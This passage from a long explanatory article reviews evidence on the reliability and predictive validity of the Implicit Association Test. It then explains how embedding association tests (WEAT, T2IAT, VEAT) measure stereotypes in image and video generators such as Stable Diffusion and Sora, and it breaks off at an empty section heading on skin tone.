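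Estimates of the processes that help people answer accurately were fairly stable over time, but estimates of the associations the test is supposed to measure were not. The models could recover those associations only moderately well from a single sitting, so Elder and colleagues leave open whether the associations change with the situation or are stable but measured with a lot of noise. Some psychologists take the first possibility further and argue that IAT scores describe situations more than people.

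A different model suggests that the usual scoring is to blame for the test's low retest reliability. Röhner and Iliescu report that Peter Kvam and colleagues obtained retest reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.90 by modelling response times and errors together. If that result holds for a range of topics, researchers have been discarding stable information each time they reduced a test to the usual score, D. It would not make the many published findings that use D any more reliable.

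### Does the score predict behaviour?

The most favourable large review, Greenwald and colleagues' own *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), combined 184 samples with 14,900 participants and found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and measures of behaviour, judgement or physiological response. Self-report had a higher average correlation, 0.361, in the 156 samples that included it. These correlations correspond to about 7.5% and 13% of the variation in those measures. Self-report predicted less well on socially sensitive topics, where people may hide their views, and in 32 samples about behaviour between Black and White people the IAT predicted significantly better than self-report. Each measure also explained some variation that the other did not.

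In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) limited their review to racial and ethnic bias, where the IAT had seemed most useful. They covered six kinds of outcome, from policy preferences to small details of behaviour and brain activity. The IAT predicted all of them poorly except brain activity, and did no better than simple questionnaires.

In a 2015 reply, Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek compared the two reviews on Black–White topics. The average correlation was 0.24 in the first and about 0.15 in the second, and they attributed most of the difference to different rules about which results to include. They also argued that even the lower figure could matter to society, because a small bias can affect many people at once or the same person many times. Their arithmetic is sound if the bias pushes in the same direction each time. If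 a person's associations partly depend on the day, as the retest figures may indicate, some of the effect will average out for that person, but a bias shared by a whole population could still accumulate.

Individual studies can be fragile too. *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* is a reanalysis of two influential studies, from 2001 and 2005, that had linked IAT scores to discriminatory behaviour. Adding the race IAT to the statistical models reduced prediction errors only very slightly, and the results did not survive reasonable changes to the analysis, such as treating outliers differently.

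The largest of the reviews suggests that the average hides how much the results depend on a study's methods. In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues pooled 217 research reports with 36,071 participants. The IAT and self-report each made a small independent contribution to predicting behaviour between groups, with standardised coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11. The correlations varied enormously between studies. Differences in method explained this variation, but the group in question and how easily people could control the behaviour did not. The correlation averaged 0.37 in thirteen studies that used a standard IAT, matched it closely to the behaviour and had several other favourable features, compared with 0.02 in six studies that scored low on these features.

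Supporters of the IAT can fairly conclude that many of the weak results come from weak studies, most of which had far too few participants. But one of the favourable features was a declared interest in the correlation between the IAT and behaviour. Researchers with that interest may design better studies, or they may be less inclined to publish when the correlation is near zero. Thirteen studies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

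Correlations also do not show whether associations cause the behaviour. If they do, changing someone's associations should change what they do. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of attempts to change scores on implicit measures. Röhner and Iliescu report that the scores changed, but often by less than 0.30 standard deviations, and that these changes did not necessarily lead to changes in behaviour.

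This is evidence against the idea that associations drive discrimination, but it isn't decisive. If scores shift by 0.30 standard deviations and behaviour depends on them as strongly as a correlation of 0.274 implies, behaviour should shift by only about 0.08 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 2,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. Scores also usually return to their old level within days. The review does undermine the practice of judging an anti-bias course by whether IAT scores fall.

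The choice of test also matters. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) used data from more than 100,000 people to compare the standard IAT with three related measures on ten intergroup topics and 250 outcomes. In one of these, the single-category IAT, participants sort only one group, such as Black people, along with good and bad words. It clearly predicted the outcomes best and added the most to what other measures predicted. Follow-up analyses suggested that associations with the stigmatised group carry most of the useful information. The standard test dilutes this information by subtracting associations with the other group.

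Röhner and Iliescu report in the same year that IATs have repeatedly outperformed such alternatives. The two findings may be compatible, because a test can agree well with other tests of attitudes, or give consistent results, without being the best predictor of an outcome. Axt, Buttrick and Feng point out this difference between convergent and predictive validity. Their result also makes it harder to assume that the subtraction in D is harmless.

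### Does it measure a separate attitude?

The weak correlation between IAT scores and self-reports could be due to random error, even if both measure the same attitude. Early accounts of the IAT suggested that it could detect attitudes people were unaware of, and this weak correlation was the main evidence. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.50 and measure exactly the same attitude, their expected correlation is only 0.50, because random error multiplies the true correlation (here 1) by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

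Ulrich Schimmack, a persistent critic of the IAT, developed this objection in a 2021 article, where he called the test a method in search of a construct. He reanalysed studies that had measured the same attitudes with several implicit and explicit methods. After allowing for measurement error and for features that similar tests share, he found little or no evidence that the IAT measured anything distinct from self-reported attitudes. He estimated that about 20% of the variation in race IAT scores reflects racial preferences. The figure for political orientation was 64%, so the test can evidently measure attitudes that people hold firmly and differ on widely.

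Kurdi, Kate Ratliff and William Cunningham replied that this evidence fits several existing theories. They argued that implicit and explicit measures can measure the same construct while the IAT still captures how the attitude operates automatically, without intention or control. They also argued that correlations between methods are only one kind of evidence for validity. Another would be, for example, an experiment showing that the test responds to newly learned associations.

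The reply supports a more modest claim than the one that made the IAT famous. Röhner and Iliescu cite research in which people predicted their own IAT results very accurately, and much better than outside observers could. Participants can also fake their results by slowing down, speeding up or changing how many errors they make in either phase. Adam Morris and Kurdi have therefore proposed the term "unintentionally revealed associations", which applies even if people know about the association and can control their response.

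Even that term may overstate what D measures, because response times also depend on how people approach the task. For instance, some participants find it harder than others to switch between sorting faces and sorting words. In *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test*, Kyle LaFollette, Doroteja Rubez and colleagues analysed data from 115,601 people on 39 topics with a model that treats each answer as a race, in which evidence for each key builds up until one reaches a threshold. A person can therefore be slow because the evidence builds up slowly, which the researchers call low decision ease, or because they set a high threshold, which is response caution.

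Researchers traditionally interpret D as reflecting how easily participants make each decision. But response caution explained significant variation in D beyond what decision ease explained. In the worked example above, D would be 0.48 whether the extra 100 milliseconds came from a conflicting association or from a participant noticing that the second pairing is tricky and taking more care to avoid mistakes.

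In Chicago Booth Review's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?* (2026), LaFollette says that a score which mixes bias with general response style needs a more complex model to separate the two. The researchers do not think their study invalidates the IAT. Caution was also the best predictor of the biases people openly reported, which suggests that it is not just a source of error in the score. Perhaps people who hold a prejudice slow down because they find the incompatible pairing more troublesome. The study weakens the claim that D measures the strength of associations in memory more than it weakens the claim that D is related to attitudes.

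### The 2026 adversarial collaboration

Critics and supporters then ran an adversarial collaboration, a study whose design both sides agree on in advance so that neither can easily dismiss the result. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) tested 2,114 White Americans. The 13 researchers included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock from the sceptical 2013 review and Eric Luis Uhlmann from the favourable 2009 review.

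The four indirect measures were the standard race IAT, a single-category IAT about Black people, an evaluative priming task and the affect misattribution procedure. In evaluative priming, a face appears briefly before a word, and the researcher measures whether the face speeds up or slows down the participant's judgement of the word as good or bad. In the affect misattribution procedure, the participant rates an unfamiliar symbol after seeing a face, and feelings about the face may affect the rating. The other measures were four questionnaires about racial attitudes and four laboratory tasks that measured discriminatory behaviour, such as deciding whether to trust a partner with money.

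The analysis used structural equation modelling, which estimates what several imperfect measures have in common and treats the rest as specific to each measure. The model had one factor, I, for the indirect measures, another, E, for the questionnaires, and a third, B, for the behaviour:

B = β₁I + β₂E + error.

The researchers also ran "multiverse analyses", which repeat the estimate under many defensible choices, to check that the result did not depend on any single choice.

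Questionnaires explained about 45% of the variation in behaviour, and indirect measures explained about a further 2.5%. In the 2025 preprint's version of the model, the coefficient for indirect measures (β₁) was about 0.16, and the correlation between indirect measures and questionnaires was 0.41. The usual formula for incremental validity gives 0.16² × (1 − 0.41²), or about 2.1%, which is close to the reported 2.5%.

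Both percentages describe factors from which the model has removed measurement error, and the four behavioural tasks had weak internal reliability. Raw test scores predict actual behaviour much less well. In *Willful Incompetence* (2025), his Replication Index blog post about the preprint, Schimmack lists the race IAT's correlations with the four tasks as 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11. The largest corresponds to about 2% of the variation in that task.

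The collaborators report limited support for an idea behind much of the research on automatic prejudice, that implicit attitudes guide people who cannot or do not try to restrain them. Indirect measures predicted behaviour better, and added more to the questionnaires' predictions, among participants with relatively low executive function (the ability to control one's thoughts and actions) or little motivation to control prejudice.

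The collaborators did not agree on what the results mean. On the optimistic reading, the study confirms in a large sample that implicit attitudes relate to discrimination and predict something that questionnaires miss. On the pessimistic reading, implicit attitudes add too little to matter much in practice, especially as simply asking people explained about 18 times as much. Both sides accept the same estimates, so they disagree largely about how big an effect has to be to matter. The answer also depends on what happens outside the laboratory, and all the collaborators want further joint research on whether the findings hold in organisations where people have to answer for their decisions.

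The large figure for self-report is surprising because the usual argument for the IAT is that people conceal their prejudice. Questionnaires evidently picked up a good deal of it, at least in this sample. Some of self-report's advantage could still have arisen because participants tried to act consistently with answers they had given in the same study, or because the behavioural tasks were almost as deliberate as a questionnaire.

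### Do the objections to the model succeed?

Schimmack's first post, Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, questions whether the model's implicit factor should be called implicit. Evaluative priming had a loading of about 0.08 on the factor, so the two shared less than 1% of their variation. The affect misattribution procedure had a loading of 0.25, or about 6%. The two IATs therefore define the factor almost by themselves, and they are nearly the same task. Someone who is bad at switching between categories, for example, could score similarly on both for reasons unrelated to race. Schimmack compares this to two thermometers in direct sunlight, which agree with each other better than with one in the shade but are not more accurate.

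The model allowed for such overlap between certain questionnaires by letting the parts specific to each of them correlate, but it assumed none between the two IATs. Schimmack is right that this assumption is hard to justify, and the data give some reason to doubt it. If the IATs measured implicit bias much better than the affect misattribution procedure, they should also predict behaviour better. But the procedure's correlations with the four tasks were 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12, slightly higher than the race IAT's on three of them. This is not conclusive, because the procedure might also pick up deliberate judgements that help to predict the tasks.

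Adding only the missing correlation leaves the model with too little information to produce a unique answer. When Schimmack also assumed that the standard IAT and the affect misattribution procedure are equally valid, the correlation between the implicit and explicit factors rose from 0.41 to 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.92). He also fitted a model in which all 12 measures, including behaviour, reflect a single attitude. It fitted poorly at first, but very well once he let three pairs of similar measures correlate beyond what that attitude explained.

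These results show that the apparent separation between implicit and explicit attitudes depends heavily on an assumption about the two IATs, but they do not show that there is only one attitude. Schimmack chose the three extra correlations after seeing where the single-attitude model failed, and choosing them this way would be expected to improve the fit. His interval for the correlation between the two factors also excludes 1, the value expected if they were identical, as he acknowledges. Neither post reports how much the implicit factor adds to predicting behaviour once the model lets the two IATs share method variance. The objection therefore undermines a confident claim of two distinct constructs, but the 2.5% estimate remains largely untested.

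Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures*, challenged that estimate. He first simulated 1,000 people whose behaviour depended on a single attitude. An explicit and an implicit test both measured this attitude imperfectly, and neither was related to behaviour in any other way. When he used both tests to predict behaviour, each made a statistically significant contribution, with coefficients of 0.19 and 0.10. The second test helps because it gives another noisy reading of the same attitude, much as a second thermometer helps to estimate the temperature.

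Structural equation modelling removes the random error in each test, but the factors can still contain error that several tests share. The questionnaires may all measure something besides the attitude, such as willingness to admit to prejudice, and the indirect measures may all be affected by fast sorting. The two factors would then be imperfect measures of one general attitude, and both could predict behaviour for that reason alone.

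Feraco reanalysed the data with a model that adds a general attitude, which had an effect of about 0.15 on behaviour. The implicit factor's own effect fell to about 0.09 and was no longer significant (p = 0.23), while the explicit factor's effect remained strong at about 0.60. He concludes that the incremental validity of implicit measures disappears when attitudes are modelled correctly.

Feraco's conclusion goes further than his model supports. This part of the model has six values to explain, the variances of three factors and the three covariances between them, but his published code estimates eight unknowns from them. Many different sets of estimates therefore fit the data equally well, and the good fit he reports is not evidence for the particular set his software returned.

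A small calculation makes the difficulty visible. Suppose the general attitude correlates at 0.64 with both the implicit and the explicit factor, which reproduces their correlation of 0.41, because 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41. Give the general attitude an effect of γ on behaviour. Each factor's covariance with behaviour then rises by 0.64γ. Lowering the direct effects of both factors by 0.45γ cancels this exactly, because each covariance falls by 0.45γ × (1 + 0.41), or about 0.64γ. Starting from the published coefficient, the implicit factor's own effect is

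0.16 − 0.45γ.

This gives the published 0.16 if γ is 0, Feraco's 0.09 if γ is 0.15, and zero if γ is about 0.35. Which of these values is right cannot be determined from the data.

Feraco's more general warning still holds. The published model implicitly sets γ to zero, which the data don't require. The 2.5% is evidence that indirect measures improve prediction when added to questionnaires, which may be all that someone choosing tests wants to know. It is much weaker evidence that a separate implicit attitude causes discrimination. To decide whether it does, researchers would need a measure of the general attitude that relies on neither sorting nor questionnaires, or an experiment that changes one kind of attitude without the other.

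None of this modelling improves the scores that visitors to Project Implicit receive. In his second Replication Index post, Schimmack estimates the correlation between the race IAT and a person's underlying bias at about 0.3. He calculates that roughly 65% of people with above-average bias would get an above-average score. For normally distributed scores the share is closer to 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Project Implicit warns against using the test for diagnosis, but according to Chicago Booth Review it still turns up in personnel evaluations and hiring discussions.

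## How is an association test run on generated images and videos?

The first embedding tests modelled on the IAT used words. The versions for images and videos use the same formulas with small changes, some of which greatly affect the scores.

### The original test for words

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It used GloVe, a set of pretrained word embeddings computed from about 840 billion words of web text. Each embedding consists of 300 numbers and depends on which other words tend to appear near the word, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between two words' embeddings in place of the IAT's response time, with high similarity corresponding to a fast response.

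The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

If "rose" has an average similarity of 0.25 to the pleasant words and 0.20 to the unpleasant ones, its score is 0.05. The effect size then compares the two sets of target words:

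d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of the scores in X and Y together.

Suppose each set has only three words. The scores are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 in the first set and −0.01, 0.00 and 0.01 in the second. The averages are 0.02 and 0.00, and the standard deviation of all six scores is about 0.014, so d is 0.02/0.014, or about 1.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

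Caliskan and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the difference. The test pools the target words, divides them into two new sets of equal size in every possible way, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Six words allow 20 such divisions. Two of them give the real difference (the original division and the one that swaps the two words scoring 0.01), and none gives a larger one. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even though the effect counts as very large.

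Like the IAT's D, this d is relative. Adding 0.05 to all six scores would make both sets clearly pleasant without changing d.

Caliskan and colleagues found the expected association for every IAT they tried. For flowers and insects, d was 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original study of people. For male and female names with career and family words, it was 1.81, compared with 0.72 in an online IAT with about 39,000 participants. These values can't be used to compare how biased web text and people are. As Caliskan and colleagues point out, the "subjects" of their test are words, so its d describes how consistently one set of words outscores the other, while the IAT's d depends on variation in how people respond.

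Caliskan and colleagues also devised a version for a single set of words, which scores each word by dividing its association by the standard deviation of its similarities to all the attribute words. They scored 50 occupations on how strongly each word is associated with female terms, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. In a preprint of the same work, they repeated the tests with embeddings from a different program, trained on news articles, and the two sets of occupation scores correlated at 0.88.

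### From words to pictures

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) applied the same formulas to image embeddings from two models, iGPT and SimCLRv2. Both had learned from 1.2 million web images without labels. iGPT learns by predicting the next pixel of an image, and SimCLRv2 by matching altered copies of the same image.

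Attributes are harder to define with pictures than with words. An image search for "pleasantness" mostly returned cartoons and pictures of the word itself, so Steed and Caliskan collected images for words that people had rated as easy to picture and either pleasant or unpleasant, such as "rainbow" and "morgue". For most other concepts they found about five images per word, preferring people and objects on plain backgrounds so that lighting or scenery would not affect the similarity.

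Steed and Caliskan tested for 15 human biases, and 8 were statistically significant in at least one of the two models. They attribute the other results to small samples, which is plausible for several, since some tests had fewer than ten pictures per group. They also checked how often the test gives false positives by randomly shuffling the flower and insect materials 1,000 times. About 1.2% of the shuffled tests were significant at the 0.01 level, close to the 1% expected by chance.

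The effect sizes were much less stable. For the same pictures of flowers and insects, d was 0.34 with iGPT and 1.69 with SimCLRv2. When the embeddings come from the model being tested, this difference is part of the result. In a test of a generator, however, the generator only makes the pictures, and another model, usually CLIP, supplies the embeddings. The score therefore depends on both models, which makes it harder to tell which model's associations it reflects.

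### Testing an image generator

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, built the Text-to-Image Association Test and tried it on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They wanted a method that, unlike counting the men and women in the pictures, would also work for pictures with no recognisable person or with several people.

The career test used neutral prompts of the form "a person focusing on" followed by a career word such as "business" or "salary", or a family word such as "home" or "children". The attribute-guided prompts were the same, but with "person" replaced by a word such as "man" or "woman". The generator produced ten pictures for each prompt, and CLIP turned each picture into an embedding.

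A neutral career picture x gets the score

Asc(x) = mean cos(x, a) over career pictures of men − mean cos(x, b) over career pictures of women.

A positive score means the picture made without a gender word looks more like the generator's pictures of men. The test scores neutral family pictures the same way, by comparing them with family pictures of men and of women. It then subtracts the average family score from the average career score and divides the result by a standard deviation to get d.

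Unlike the word test, T2IAT uses different attribute pictures for each concept. The advantage is that desks and laptops should appear in the career pictures of both men and women, and so roughly cancel out. But the two concepts are then measured against different standards. If the generator draws men and women very differently at work but almost identically at home, career pictures will get more extreme scores than family pictures even if both have the same share of men.

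The tests of pleasantness work similarly. Wang and colleagues added words such as "love" or "murder" to a neutral prompt, then checked which version the neutral pictures resembled more. Their permutation test used 1,000 random divisions instead of all possible ones, and counted large differences in either direction. Five of their eight tests gave these results:

| Comparison | Attributes | Difference in average score | p | d |
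|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers vs insects | Pleasant vs unpleasant | 0.033 | < 0.001 | 1.49 |
| European American vs African American names | Pleasant vs unpleasant | 0.011 | 0.270 | 0.32 |
| Straight vs gay | Pleasant vs unpleasant | 0.033 | 0.003 | 1.11 |
| Science vs arts | Male vs female | 0.019 | 0.200 | 0.19 |
| Career vs family | Male vs female | 0.026 | < 0.001 | 0.64 |

The generator's pictures thus showed the stereotypical associations for sexuality and careers, and the harmless one for flowers. The results for names and science went in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the generator has no human-like bias about science and art, but this is too strong, since a p-value of 0.20 doesn't rule out a modest association. Another test, on skin tone, found a significant association in the opposite direction to the usual human one.

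Wang and colleagues also scored individual occupations, with 100 neutral, 100 masculine and 100 feminine pictures for each. Computer programmers and pharmacists leaned towards men, while librarians and elementary school teachers leaned towards women. Chefs and police officers had no clear lean.

Wang and colleagues then calculated the same scores from CLIP's embeddings of the prompts, to see whether the generator strengthens associations already present in the text. For computer programmers, the score went from −0.0039 in the text to 0.0186 in the pictures, and the scores for most other occupations also moved away from zero. They call this stereotype amplification. However, this comparison works only if a gap of 0.01 between two sentences means as much as the same gap between two pictures. Short prompts that differ in one word may have very similar embeddings whatever the word is, so the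 text scores would be close to zero even without any amplification. The change for programmers from slightly female to male is harder to explain this way, although −0.0039 is barely different from zero.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 is now old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The procedure can be run on any model able to generate many pictures.

### Testing a video generator

In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) extended the test to videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Sora had no public programming interface at the time, so they typed in the prompts by hand and downloaded the results. They collected 3,660 videos in 122 sets of 30. Most prompts about people had the form "A video of the face of a nurse on a gray background", with the occupation, award or group filled in. To represent pleasantness, they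 used ten words, such as "heaven" and "friend", and made three videos for each.

CLIP embeds still images, so a video has to become a series of them. Sun and colleagues took a frame every quarter of a second from each five-second video and averaged the 20 embeddings, f₁ to f₂₀:

v = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₂₀) / 20.

The average ignores the order of the frames, so a video played backwards gets the same embedding. Something visible for only one second contributes a fifth of the total. Neither limitation matters much for a face in front of a grey wall, and Sun and colleagues say the averaging works because their videos are simple and contain little movement. An audit of how women and men act in a longer scene would need a different embedding, because a person handing over a report and a person receiving one could produce nearly the same average.

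From there, the Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) follows the word test exactly. It compares both groups with the same attribute videos and divides by the standard deviation over all the target videos. These are the results for pleasantness, where a positive d means that the first group is closer to the pleasant videos:

| First group | Second group | d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.54 |
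| Musical instruments | Weapons | 1.18 |
| European American names | African American names | 1.04 |
| European Americans | African Americans | 1.13 |
| Women | Men | 1.07 |
| European American men | African American men | 1.41 |
| European American women | European American men | 1.15 |
| African American women | European American men | 1.35 |
| African American women | European American women | 0.24 |

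The race result differed between men and women. European American men were much closer to the pleasant videos than African American men, but among women the small difference went the other way and was not significant (p = 0.351). An auditor who reported only the overall 1.13 would probably mislead readers about how the generator portrays Black women.

All 30 videos of African American men came from one prompt, so a tiny p-value shows that more videos from the two prompts would probably differ in the same way, but not that videos from differently worded prompts would.

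#### Occupations and awards

An occupation has no natural opposite, so Sun and colleagues used a one-group version, SC-VEAT, for 17 occupations and 7 awards. It measures whether the videos of, for example, lawyers lie closer to videos of men or of women, and divides the average score by its standard deviation within that set of videos:

d = mean score in X / standard deviation of the scores in X.

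The occupation scores correlated at 0.93 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who are men, and at 0.83 with the percentage who are White. The scores for awards (the six Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award for computing) correlated at 0.88 with the share of winners who are male and at 0.99 with the share who are not Black.

The correlation of 0.99 for awards is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends largely on the peace prize, where about 11% of winners are Black. The share is about 3% for literature, 1% for economics, and zero for chemistry, physics, medicine and the Turing Award. The share of women varies much more across occupations, from 5% of airline pilots to 96% of secretaries, so the correlation of 0.93 there is better evidence of a graded relationship.

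A correlation is also unaffected by a shift that changes every occupation's score equally. The five occupations chosen for their association with Black workers still leaned towards European Americans, with an average d of 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the five chosen for their association with White workers. White people are the majority in all of the first five too, from 55% of security guards to 63% of cashiers, so this lean isn't necessarily a distortion. But a generator could make every occupation look much whiter than it is and still produce a correlation of 0.83. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the generator copies the workforce accurately, which is a separate question from how far the correlation supports the test.

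#### The debiasing prompts

Sun and colleagues then tried to reduce the associations by adding the sentence "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" to the prompt. A second version used "response" instead of "output". The sentence came from research on language models, some of which can correct themselves when asked.

In Sora, the added sentence generally moved scores towards women and Black people, regardless of where they started. Scores for occupations associated with men or White people moved close to zero, as intended. But scores for nurses and elementary school teachers, which already leaned towards women, moved further that way. Scores for janitors and postal workers shifted from leaning slightly towards European Americans to leaning towards African Americans. The gender score for the Nobel Peace Prize (negative means closer to women) went from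 −0.10 to −0.23 with one version and −0.26 with the other.

If the sentence lowers every score by δ, an occupation that starts at d ends at d − δ, which is further from zero whenever d is less than δ/2. If δ is 0.4, an occupation at 0.9 improves to 0.5, but one at 0.1 moves to −0.3. Sora's scores did not all move by the same amount, but the pattern is similar.

The paper's abstract describes this as a steady reduction in the magnitude of the effects, which is misleading because the magnitude grew for some occupations. The discussion is clearer, and the results support its warning against adding such sentences indiscriminately. An average over all 17 occupations could improve while depictions of nurses and janitors became more stereotyped.

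#### Sora since the study

Nobody can now repeat the study as Sun and colleagues ran it. They tested the original Sora, although OpenAI had already announced a successor in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). In March 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that the company would close the app, the website and the programming interface. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the app and website closed on April 26 and the programming interface was due to follow on September 24. In October, Gray's *Sora UK 2026* (2026) described Sora as closed worldwide. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports a plan to bring it back, but a revived Sora may well be a different model with different defaults.

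No published study appears to have run VEAT on a newer video generator. Sun and colleagues say the method would work on others, including open ones, which a company could not withdraw once people had downloaded them. Until someone tests another generator, the VEAT results describe one discontinued product and may not apply to video generators in general.

### How large is a "large" effect?

The tests all report an effect size called d, which makes it tempting to line them up:

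| Test | Standard deviation taken over | Flowers vs insects | European vs African American | Career vs family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAT | People | 1.35 | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| WEAT (words) | Both target sets | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.81 |
| Steed and Caliskan, iGPT | Both target sets | 0.34 | −0.62 | 0.62 |
| Steed and Caliskan, SimCLRv2 | Both target sets | 1.69 | −0.57 | 0.74 |
| T2IAT (images) | "Pooled" | 1.49 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
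| VEAT (videos) | Both target sets | 1.54 | 1.04 | Not tested |

In the flowers column, WEAT, T2IAT and VEAT agree almost perfectly, but this may be a coincidence because their formulas may differ. Wang and colleagues divide by a "pooled" standard deviation, which normally means the typical spread within each group. The other embedding tests divide by the standard deviation across both groups combined, which also includes the difference between the groups.

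The six scores from the earlier example show the difference. Within each set of three, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the gap of 0.02 gives a d of 2.0. Over all six scores the standard deviation is about 0.014, and the same gap gives 1.4. For two groups of equal size, the two versions are related approximately by

d(all) = d(within) / √(1 + d(within)²/4).

The value of d(all) can't exceed 2, because widening the gap between the groups also widens the overall spread. The within-group version has no such limit. If Wang and colleagues used it, their 1.49 for flowers corresponds to about 1.20 on VEAT's scale, and VEAT's 1.54 corresponds to about 2.4 on theirs. The choice hardly matters near the threshold for a large effect, where 0.80 on VEAT's scale is 0.87 on the within-group scale, but it matters a good deal for ranking generators or claiming that videos are as biased as images.

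SC-VEAT, which scores one group at a time, would give the first set in the example a score of 2.0 and the second a score of 0. Sun and colleagues' d of 0.93 for an occupation is therefore not on the same scale as their d of 1.13 for a comparison of two groups.

A more basic problem is that d does not show how small the difference in similarity is. Similarities can range from −1 to 1, and the "large" effect for flowers in T2IAT comes from a difference of 0.033. The test of science and arts had a difference of 0.019, almost three quarters of the 0.026 for career and family, but its d was less than a third as large because its pictures varied more. Dividing each difference by its d gives a standard deviation of about 0.10 for science and arts and 0.04 for career and family.

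A small gap can still matter. If CLIP gives nearly all pictures of faces similarities between 0.7 and 0.8, a difference of 0.03 is a sizeable part of that range, so it is reasonable to divide by the spread. But the spread also depends on the auditor's prompts. Asking for a face on a grey background makes the videos more alike, which shrinks the standard deviation and raises d even if the gap stays the same. If more uniform videos halved the variation within each set in the example, the gap would still be 0.02, but d would rise from 2.0 to 4.0 with the within-group standard deviation, and from 1.4 to 1.7 with the overall one.

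*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), a thesis on bias in language models, cites a 2019 proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and advises treating its results with caution. The proof concerns word embeddings, but the tests for images and videos use the same basic calculation.

The direction of a result is still informative, and a permutation test is valid with either standard deviation, as long as the auditor uses the same one for every division. But a "large" d means that the two groups' scores overlap relatively little, which can happen even when viewers would barely notice a difference between the pictures. Auditors could make their results much easier to compare by publishing each group's average score and spread, so that anyone could calculate either version of d.

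## Do association scores track the generator's stereotypes or something else?

An association score can suggest a stereotype in the generator when it really reflects a stereotype in the encoder (the model, usually CLIP, that supplies the embeddings) or an odd choice of words to represent an idea. T2IAT and VEAT both compared their scores with human judgements, and the two agreed mainly where the differences were large and obvious.

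### Comparisons with human judgement

Sun and colleagues made 30 videos for each of ten themes from OASIS, a collection of photographs that people rated from unpleasant to pleasant on a seven-point scale. They scored each theme by whether its videos were closer to VEAT's pleasant or unpleasant videos. These scores correlated at 0.91 with the human ratings.

All ten themes come from the ends of the scale. People gave lakes, beaches, rainbows, fireworks and penguins average ratings between 6.2 and 6.4, and gave war, tumours, animal carcasses, garbage dumps and fire ratings between 1.4 and 1.6. The correlation therefore depends almost entirely on the gap between the two clusters. Replacing the human ratings with a 1 for every pleasant theme and a 0 for every unpleasant one also gives a correlation of 0.91. Within each cluster, themes that people rated about equally got quite different VEAT scores.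 Lakes scored 0.47 and penguins 0.09, while tumours scored −0.23 and war −0.93. The check shows that VEAT can distinguish very pleasant themes from very unpleasant ones, but not that it can measure the much smaller differences one would expect between videos of two groups of people.

Few users would ask for VEAT's faces on grey backgrounds, so Sun and colleagues made 30 more videos from more detailed prompts, such as a librarian eating lunch or an airline pilot talking to air traffic control. They made five videos for each of four occupations and two awards, and three annotators labelled the perceived gender and race of the people shown. For the categories that VEAT had associated with European Americans, over 90% of the new videos matched that association. The gender labels were also as expected.

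This is good evidence that Sora's defaults persist in more natural scenes. It is weaker evidence that the VEAT score is valid, because it compares annotators' labels for the new videos with VEAT results for the old ones. Nobody reports VEAT results for the richer scenes, where averaging the frames is more likely to lose information.

For T2IAT, Wang and colleagues showed three students 20 pictures per concept, all made from neutral prompts. The students chose whether each picture was closer to "pleasant" or "unpleasant", or to "male" or "female". The table compares their choices with the test's effect sizes.

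| Comparison | Students' choice counted | First concept | Second concept | T2IAT's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers vs insects | Pleasant | 100% | 15% | 1.49 |
| Musical instruments vs weapons | Pleasant | 90% | 5% | 0.53 |
| Science vs arts | Male | 75% | 30% | 0.19 |
| Career vs family | Male | 75% | 40% | 0.64 |

The students' judgments and T2IAT agree on the direction of every association but differ on the sizes. The students saw the same 85-point gap for instruments and weapons as for flowers and insects, yet the test's result for instruments and weapons was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). They also saw a wider gender gap between science and arts than between career and family, while the test showed a clear association only for career and family. The forced choice may have exaggerated the students' gaps, because they could not call a picture neutral. Even so, the pictures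 of science and arts seem to contain a gender difference that T2IAT did not detect.

Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.55 between the scores and the students' choices, and conclude that the scores properly represent human perception. If the figure covers all eight concepts, the students and the test put 21 pairs of concepts in the same order and 6 in the opposite order, and the correlation just misses the usual threshold for significance. Most of those pairs also mix the two kinds of question, for example by comparing how pleasant flowers are with how male careers are. Such comparisons have no sensible answer, so agreement on them is weak evidence that the scores match human perception. The students did not rate the pictures for race, skin tone, sexuality or religion, which an auditor would most want to check.

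### The skin-tone reversal

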